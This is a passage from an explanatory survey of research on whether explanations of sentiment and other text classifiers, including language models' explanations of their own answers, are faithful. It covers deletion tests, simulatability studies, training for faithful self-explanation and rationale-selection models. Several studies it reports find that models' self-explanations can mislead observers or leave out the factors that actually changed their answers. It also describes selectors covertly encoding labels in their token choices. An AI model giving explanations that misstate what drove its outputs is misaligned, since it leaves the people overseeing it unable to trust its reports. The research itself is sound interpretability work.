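ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's, which took roughly 20 minutes per sentence, but the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. The test may be too crude to separate good scores from bad ones. Deleting a single word hardly changed the stated confidence, and none of the three rankings predicted the changes that did occur.

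Asking ChatGPT for word scores also changed its accuracy. It labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label, 88% when it gave the label and then scored the words, and 85% when it scored the words first. The order also affected the scores. In a sentence praising a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", "conflicted" got −0.5 when the scores came first and +0.8 when the label came first. Scores produced under one prompt may therefore not explain a label produced under another.

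### Naming the words before editing them

A model can edit a review until its own label changes, instead of listing words. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, using ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews from the older collection and on e-SNLI. Over both tasks, each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

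In one version, the model first named the key evidence for its label and then edited that evidence. This made its edits smaller. It also made the explanations more plausible, since the edits fell more often on passages that people had marked, but less faithful, since they reversed the label less often.

However, an edit can pass the check of Madsen and colleagues without being precise. One of Llama 2's rewrites of the Ned Kelly review passed after replacing nearly every complaint with praise and calling the film a "must-see", so it doesn't show which original words mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports the same trade-off on tabular data, where the models' edits either changed more than necessary or failed to change the answer.

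### A dispute over the tests

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper without experiments, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which remove words do not suit a model's explanations of its own labels. They give three main reasons. The same prompt can produce different labels and explanations on different runs. Small changes such as a missing comma can change the answer, so if the label changes after the listed words are removed, their loss may not be the cause. And a model may still label a review after every sentiment word is removed, because it draws on what it learned in training.

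Better experiments can address the first two problems without abandoning removal tests, since repeated runs and random controls can measure both. The third is harder, because a label can survive redaction for more than one reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that its survival can count as evidence against the list, but repetition in a long review can also preserve the label, and the check can't distinguish the two cases.

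They would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps people decide and act. Its faithfulness would still need testing, because they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

Another approach removes nothing and asks whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about such things as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, with no sentiment task. A second model saw one answer and predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

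gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

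The study also has evidence that a model's explanations don't only repeat what sounds reasonable. If they did, a stronger model should write more useful ones. But explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less than the model's own, even when the other models were stronger. These were free-text explanations of cases with a few named features, so the result may not hold for a list of words from a 300-token review.

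Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a similar test on question answering, and the explanations they tested included computed scores put into words. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to prediction accuracy across three models.

| Explanation | Added accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
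| Model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A single word selected by a removal method did not help predict the model's answers. A whole sentence helped more than the explanation the model gave after answering, and the model's reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so most of the benefit came from information about the question rather than anything particular to Llama.

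### Training a model to name the right word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2, to name the most important word in a tweet. The tweets averaged 13 words. For each tweet, they computed leave-one-out scores by replacing words with [REDACTED], and used the highest-scoring word as the target answer. They trained the models on 50,000 of these examples.

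The table shows how often redacting the named word changed the label. The first three rows come from new tweets and the last from a sample of training tweets.

| Source of the word | Tulu-2 7B | Tulu-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Model trained only on correct labels | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| Model trained on leave-one-out words | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| Leave-one-out itself | 34.2% | 30.4% |

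The trained models score close to the method they learned from, without its extra runs. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad explanation, since the last row shows that even the word with the largest effect changes the label of only about a third of the tweets.

Some of the gain carried over to lists of several words and to new tasks. The share of lists that changed the label rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the smaller model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the larger one. On tasks absent from its training, the larger model gained only 7.2 points for sentence pairs and 4.4 for news topics. Its successful answers were often "not", "hate" or "love" for tweets and names such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it was not just repeating the sentiment words it used most often.

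Leave-one-out can underrate repeated praise, because removing one positive word changes the prediction little when others remain. The trained model also inherits this problem, which matters far more in an IMDB review than in a 13-word tweet. Doi and colleagues did not test long reviews.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model's explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. Mentioning every insertion therefore earns no reward when the insertion had no effect, whereas a long list of words can pass the redaction check.

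The measure of success was the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, training raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on tasks left out of the training. If half the insertions matter and the explanations mention half, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanations are right about 83% of the insertions. The tasks involved common sense and sentence pairs, not sentiment.

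In a separate experiment, the team trained the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The predictions became fairly accurate, but the models' explanations still failed to mention the insertions that changed their answers. A model can therefore contain usable information about what influences it and still omit it from its explanations. The rewarded training also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on hints about the user's preferred answer, but training on those hints did not improve its results on random words. Qwen did not improve in either direction.

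## Can a classifier be built so that its highlights are faithful?

Most of the methods described so far explain classifiers trained only for accuracy. Another approach is to build a classifier that labels a review from a few selected words and never receives the rest. The highlight then shows all the text the classifier received.

### Selecting words before classifying

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first, the selector, reads the whole review and computes a probability of keeping each token. The program draws a selection from these probabilities, and the second network, the classifier, receives only the kept tokens. If zₜ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for any other, the training cost is

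cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term penalises long selections and the third penalises scattered ones. Keeping "a waste of time" as one phrase in the middle of a review adds 4λ₁ + 2λ₂, while keeping four separate words adds 4λ₁ + 8λ₂. Nobody marks the right words in advance. Training draws several selections for each review and makes those with a lower total loss more probable.

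Lei and colleagues tested this approach on beer reviews rather than film reviews, and measured how plausible the highlights were. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for words chosen by attention weight.

Training the two networks together is unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH. Its four authors are the two pairs who had disagreed about attention the year before. FRESH has three steps:

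1. Train an ordinary BERT classifier on full reviews and compute importance scores with any attribution method.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens of each review, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and discard the rest.
3. Train a second BERT classifier on the kept text alone, and use it to label new reviews shortened in the same way.

FRESH is faithful by construction in the sense that its second classifier never receives the discarded words, so it can't have used them. The scores from the first step don't have to be faithful, because the label to be explained comes from the second classifier. But the guarantee covers only the selection as a whole. The film reviews in this experiment average 728 words, so a 30% selection contains about 218 words, and the guarantee doesn't distinguish "waste" from "the" among them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't explain why it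 selected those words or how the second classifier uses them.

The table shows how much the selection lowers accuracy, measured by F1. The film reviews are from Pang and Lee's older collection, and the SST sentences average 17 words. Ranges cover both ways of selecting, by token and by passage.

| Classifier | Film reviews, 30% of words kept | SST sentences, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 0.95 | 0.90 |
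| FRESH with attention weights | 0.93–0.94 | 0.81 |
| FRESH with gradients | 0.93–0.94 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Joint training, as in Lei and colleagues | 0.83–0.87 | 0.71–0.74 |

FRESH loses only one or two points on long reviews, but at least nine on single sentences, where it keeps three or four words. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports a gain on Yelp reviews, from 96.9 to 97.1, with DeepLIFT scores, though the result depends on the attribution method.

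The small loss on long reviews is weak evidence that the selection is good, because such reviews state their verdict more than once. Jain and colleagues asked people to label 100 film reviews from excerpts. The labels were correct 92% of the time with a passage chosen by FRESH and 84% of the time with a random passage of the same length.

### A comma for praise, a full stop for complaint

Joint training has a loophole. The selector reads the whole review, so it can compute the label itself and signal it to the classifier through its choice of tokens. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe such a code made of punctuation marks. Suppose every review contains at least one comma and one full stop:

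| Review | Label computed by the selector | Token kept | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | , | positive |
| "Slow, loud and far too long." | negative | . | negative |

The classifier can match the selector's accuracy exactly just by learning that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", although neither mark expresses an opinion.

Training can favour this code over a meaningful selection. Suppose, in an example with invented predictions, that λ₁ is 0.01 and there is no penalty for scattered words. If the selector keeps "warm" and "funny" and the classifier predicts 0.90 where the true value is 1, the loss is 0.10² + 2 × 0.01 = 0.03. If the selector keeps only the comma and the classifier predicts 0.99, the loss is 0.01² + 0.01 = 0.0101. The code's loss is about a third as large because it keeps one token instead of two and the prediction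 is more accurate.

The highlighted comma is faithful to the classifier, which based its label on that comma. But the comma doesn't explain why the system as a whole called the review positive. The system did so because of the words "warm" and "funny", which only the selector used.

The selector can encode the label by its choice of token, even without using punctuation. Picking one token out of 292 can distinguish 292 cases, and a sentiment label needs only two. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature. If there are more positions than classes, the selector can also signal how confident it is.

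Yu and colleagues found signs of such signalling when they gave the selector a predicted label as an extra input. On short passages about a beer's appearance, the classifier reached 87.0% accuracy from the selected words, compared with 87.1% from the full text. But the selector was discarding useful evidence, because a separate classifier reached 85.8% from the words it discarded and only 83.1% from those discarded by a random selection. The selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no" from one complaint about a beer that looked like swamp water.

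They add a third network that predicts the label from the discarded words, and during training they penalise the selector whenever that network is accurate. Accuracy on the discarded words fell to 73.6%, while accuracy on the selected words dropped slightly, to 85.3%. The penalty discourages the comma code because that code leaves "warm" and "funny" among the discarded words, where the third network can use them. In a long film review, however, the selector would have to keep nearly every expression of praise, which conflicts with the requirement that the selection be short.

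FRESH trains its parts separately, so training doesn't reward selecting words that encode the label. The selected words can still carry information about it. If the first classifier labels a mixed review positive, its highest-scoring words may be mostly praise, and the second classifier then labels a one-sided excerpt. Discarding the complaints helped produce that label, even though the second classifier never used them.

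### Explainers trained for a fixed model

The same pair of networks can explain an existing classifier. *Learning to Explain: An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Model Interpretation* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, in which the first network picks ten words from a review and the second learns to predict the classifier's output from them. L2X uses a smooth approximation of the random choice of words so that both networks can be trained with ordinary gradients. After training, explaining a new review takes one run of the first network, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the classifier.

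Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that labelled 90% of IMDB test reviews correctly. The network returned its original label for 90.8% of reviews when given only the ten words L2X selected, with zeros in place of the others. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time, excluding reviews they judged neutral.

Training an explainer does not guarantee more informative words. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022), 30 students inferred the sentiment of 50 IMDB reviews from ten words per review. They were right 83.0% of the time when L2X chose the words, 84.1% with LIME and 90.1% with the paper's own trained explainer. Like the earlier test with Tencent employees, this one measures how well the words reveal the sentiment, not whether the classifier relied on them.

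The adversarial method of Liang and colleagues, whose highlights the first section described, gives the explainer the classifier's output as an extra input. It also trains an opponent, much like Yu and colleagues' third network, to predict that output from the unselected words. The table shows how often the original classifier kept its label on IMDB reviews when it received only the ten selected words, and when it received only the rest of the review.

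| Explainer | Ten words only | All other words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| L2X | 89.2% | 82.9% |
| LIME | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | 98.5% | 59.1% |
| The same without the opponent | 78.3% | 97.6% |

The last row suggests that the loophole also affects film reviews. Without the opponent, removing the ten words almost never changed the label, and the original classifier reproduced the label from those words alone for only 78.3% of reviews. But a new classifier trained on those selections reproduced it for 99.3%. The explainer receives the label and probably encodes it in its choice of words, using a code that a newly trained network can learn but the original classifier can't.

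With the opponent, the two classifiers agree, at 98.5% and 98.7%. The 98.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an explainer that receives the label "negative" can pick ten complaints from a mixed review, and those will probably make any competent classifier predict "negative". The other column is more convincing, since removing the ten words changed the label of 41% of reviews, compared with 17% for L2X.

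Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the loophole in L2X using images of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel per image, and its second network identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. To check whether the pixel contained enough information to identify the digit, they trained an independent network on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. This network wasn't trained on L2X's selections, so it couldn't learn a code. It identified the digit from the same single pixels with 11.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

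Their own method, REAL-X, prevents the code by training the second network only on random selections. REAL-X's accuracy on the digits was 93.8%, and the independent network still reached 86.7% from the pixels REAL-X chose. They did not test it on text. On IMDB, the 90.8% for L2X comes from the original classifier, which never learned a code either, so a code is unlikely to explain much of that result. The accuracy of L2X's own second network would not be useful evidence, because that network could have learned a code.

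Jethani and colleagues also show that a selector may leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In one artificial dataset, the last of eleven numbers determines whether the label depends on the first two or the next four. L2X selected the eleventh number in 24.3% of cases, and REAL-X selected it in every case. In a film review, "spoof" could similarly determine whether "cheap effects" is a complaint. A selector could use "spoof" to choose which other words to highlight without ever highlighting "spoof" itself.

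### Scores that predict the effect of a change

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build explanations into the training of a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. They call importance scores faithful if they meet two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict what happens to the logit when somebody changes the input or the model's internal state:

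|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

If "dull" has a score of −1.5, hiding it should raise the logit by 1.5. A rise of 1.4 would satisfy a tolerance ξ of 0.2 but not one of 0.05. The second condition, validity, is that training has prepared the model for such changes. Steerling-8B learns to restore masked words in texts with anywhere from none to all of the words masked, so its training covers inputs with missing words. This masking happens during pretraining, whereas the masked classifiers in the section on deletion tests were trained on masked text during fine-tuning.

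By this definition, whether scores are faithful depends on which changes are tested. Steerling-8B uses leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when each word is masked, so they are automatically faithful for masking single words. But in the toy model, this method would give "excellent" and "superb" scores of 0 because masking either word alone has no effect. Those scores would be unfaithful for masking both words, which does change the output.

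Steerling-8B's outputs can also be explained by concepts, such as a topic or a tone. A layer before the output computes each logit as a sum of contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, plus a remainder. These contributions are exact, as they were for the hidden states in the 2019 attention models, but they have a similar limitation. A large contribution from "sarcasm" would not show which words of the review activated that concept. A concept's name may also be incomplete, since one labelled "sports" could carry information about gender.

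In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These main results show that the design is practical, but they do not test whether its word scores reveal a shortcut in film reviews.

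### Integrated gradients without numerical error

*Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) describes a small transformer whose integrated gradients can be computed exactly. The model uses products and squares in place of the usual nonlinear steps, partly so that it could run on optical and quantum hardware. If its divisors stay fixed at their values for the full input, the probability of an answer is a polynomial of degree at most 200 in the strengths of the words. Its slope then has degree at most 199, so a standard integration rule with 100 points integrates it exactly.

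On e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the model's word scores added up to the required total to within 10⁻¹³. Its accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 77.8% for a model that ignores word order. The next table shows how often deleting the top-ranked word changed the answer on 1,000 test pairs.

| Ranking | New model | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53% | 55% |
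| Integrated gradients | 44% | 32% |
| Gradient × input | 43% | 14% |
| Attention weights | 31% | 34% |
| Random | 5–6% | 5–6% |

Leave-one-out does best almost by definition, because the test deletes one word and leave-one-out scores come from making every such deletion. The more informative result is that gradient × input, which takes one backward pass, found a decisive word about as often as exact integrated gradients. The exact sum did not produce a better first choice.

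The shape of the polynomial helps to explain the tie. When all the words are scaled by a fraction α that grows from 0 to 1, the output stays near zero for most of the way and then rises steeply, roughly like αᵏ with k between 30 and 45. If the output were exactly proportional to αᵏ, the slope at α would be αᵏ⁻¹ times the final slope. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so integrated gradients would equal gradient × input divided by k, and both methods would rank the words the same way.

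Fixing the divisors did help with the lowest-ranked words. Deleting the bottom five changed 1% of answers when words were ranked by the exact scores, and 6% when they were ranked by the model's ordinary gradient × input. But the scores are exact only for the version of the model with fixed divisors. Deleting a word changes the divisors, so the scores may not predict the result.

Tongloy and colleagues also compared the rankings with the words that annotators had marked. The top words by exact score matched the marked words in 52% of cases. A ranking of the tokens from last to first, which uses no model, matched in 59%, but deleting the first token in that ranking changed only 6% to 8% of the answers.
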